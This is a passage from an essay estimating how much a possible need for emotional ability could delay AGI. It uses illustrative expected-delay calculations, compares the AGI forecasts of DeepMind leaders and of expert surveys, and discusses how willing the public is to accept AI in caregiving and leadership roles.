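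expected delay = P(the ability is required) × P(it is still missing when the rest is ready) × years needed to add it

P means probability, and the second probability assumes that the ability is required. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI requires the ability and, if it does, a 20% chance that the ability is still missing at that point. If adding it would take ten years, the expected delay is 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.6 years, or about seven months.

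No one can measure these inputs precisely. Here is what the calculation gives for someone who finds the argument convincing and someone who does not:

| | Required | Still missing | Years to add | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 years |
| Believer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 15 | 10.8 years |
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.015 years, or about 5 days |

Doubling any one input doubles the delay, so the input that matters most is the one people can reasonably disagree about most. We can find it by starting from the illustration and changing one input at a time, first to the sceptic's value and then to the believer's.

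| Input changed | With the sceptic's value | With the believer's value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ability is required | 0.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Whether it is still missing | 0.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Years needed to add it | 0.18 years | 0.9 years |

The chance that emotional ability is still missing affects the expected delay most, though only slightly more than the chance that it is required. Most of the debate about Damasio's patients concerns whether it is required. But even someone certain that AGI requires emotional ability should expect little delay if engineers are likely to supply it along the way. With a 2% chance that it is missing and ten years to add it, the expected delay is 1 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 years.

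Researchers can also get better evidence about what AI systems lack than about whether emotion is required, because they can test AI systems directly but cannot test every possible mind.

The inputs also depend on what "emotion" means. These figures are again only illustrations, but they roughly follow the evidence for each meaning:

| Meaning of "emotion" | Required | Still missing | Years to add | Expected delay |
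|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | 0.95 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 years |
| Skill with other people's emotions | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.1 years |
| Felt emotion | 0.02 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.5 years |

An agent almost certainly needs some way to rank its options, but engineers already have several, including value functions. AI may well lack felt emotion, and nobody knows how to add it, but there is little reason to think AGI requires it. Even if the three delays were additive, they would total only about 1.1 years.

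Switching meanings halfway through produces a much longer delay. Taking "required" from the first row and the other two figures from the last row gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 30, or about 26 years. Marsh's essay makes this kind of switch. A 26-year delay would be reasonable only if wanting had to be felt.

The formula has a few weaknesses. If emotion were the only ability AI still lacked, that would suggest it was unusually hard, so it might take more than ten years. On the other hand, engineers would by then have help from AI systems that matched people at everything else, including AI research. An average also hides the possible outcomes. In the first illustration, the average delay is seven months, but the actual delay would be either zero (a 94% chance) or ten years (a 6% chance).

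The formula gives no useful forecast if there is any chance that engineers can never add the ability. Even a one in a thousand chance of an infinite delay makes the average delay to AGI infinite.

It is better to treat "never" as a limit on how confident a forecast can be:

chance of AGI by a certain date = (1 − chance of never) × chance by that date if AGI is possible

Suppose a forecaster would otherwise give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. If there is a 30% chance that AGI requires emotion and a 5% chance that no machine can have emotion, the chance that AGI is impossible for this reason is 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. The forecast falls from 80% to about 79%. Someone more convinced of both claims, who puts those chances at 90% and 50%, gets a 45% chance that AGI is impossible, and the forecast falls to 44%.

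The argument about emotion could therefore make the largest difference to the forecast that AI will never surpass humans. This is also the use of the argument with the least evidence, because it requires emotion to be both necessary for surpassing humans and impossible for a machine.

### What current forecasts take into account

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, brought forward his forecast for AGI several times in 2026. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 traces the changes in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April, he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. Two months later, he expected it in three to five years, give or take a year. By October, he had shortened that to two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029.

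Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which would presumably include social ones. But 澎湃新闻 attributes his growing confidence partly to Isomorphic Labs, his drug discovery company, and he wants to use AGI to study fundamental physics. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that he has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knew only what scientists knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. A system could pass this test without having social abilities such as being able to comfort a child.

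Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including the kind that produces new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. He previously put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In November 2026, Digg reported that he had given a provisional estimate of 65% for minimal AGI before 2028.

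Legg helped write Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties, so his idea of AGI probably includes social cognition. If he had ignored emotion completely, the first illustration's 6% chance of a delay long enough to miss his date would lower his forecast from 65% to about 61%. If he has already allowed for emotion, his forecast should stay at 65%.

Of the three, only Ilya Sutskever is known for connecting emotion with what AI lacks. In November 2025, he told Patel that a system that could learn as well as a human, and then become superhuman, was five to twenty years away, or between 2030 and 2045. His range is later and much wider than Hassabis's, but emotion is probably not the main reason, since he was more concerned about how poorly models generalise.

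Surveys of experts give later dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation being fully automatable, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. The wording changed the answer by 69 years, several times the delay that even the believer in the calculation would expect emotion to cause.

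The researchers answered in late 2023, and Todd found that experts had since predicted slower progress than actually occurred. He also suggests, as a rough correction for AI company leaders, that what they say will happen in six months tends to take six to 18. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine. It may not hold, since Todd tested it on only 18 months of progress, but the uncertainty it suggests is much larger than the seven months in the first illustration.

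### Matching people and being accepted by them

A machine could do the work as well as a good nurse, teacher or manager and still not get the job. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation or how quickly AI will spread through the economy. Grace also separated ability from adoption by telling the surveyed researchers to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member.

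Evidence suggests that people care who is comforting them. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. The effect was weaker when people knew that an AI had written the reply. The words were equally good in both cases, so better emotional skill would not necessarily remove this difference.

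Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, asked Americans which occupations they would be willing to see automated. People supported automating 30% of them with AI as it was then, and 58% when the AI was described as doing the work better and more cheaply than humans. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance and could fade as AI improves. But people thought automating about 12% of occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, would be morally wrong however good the AI was.

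These are survey answers, and people may behave differently when the wait for a human therapist is six months. People have also confided in machines with no emotional ability. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but soon after she began talking to it, she asked him to leave the room. People can therefore accept a machine as a confidant decades before it has emotional ability, or long after.

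In leadership, the law may matter more than preference. A British company must have at least one human director, however well an AI might run it. Voters and employees may also want a leader they can hold responsible, which they can't do with a machine that loses nothing when it fails. Parents may want the same of whoever looks after their children.

Some predictions about emotion are really about such preferences. In a May 2025 essay about life in 2035, published by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, Alexa Raad expected AI to be everywhere but thought that empathy and the capacity for deep personal connection would remain part of being human. That could be true even if machines outperformed people on every test of emotional skill, just as people still run races although cars are faster.

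Under most definitions of AGI, whether people accept AI in a job does not affect the date AGI arrives. It can matter under OpenAI's definition, because the value of some work depends on who does it. If a patient is paying for an hour with another person, an AI cannot outperform a human therapist at providing that. But the definition requires AI to outperform humans only at "most" work, and the occupations that Friis and Riley found people consider off limits to AI are a small minority. Human preferences could keep many carers and teachers employed long after AI had met the definition.
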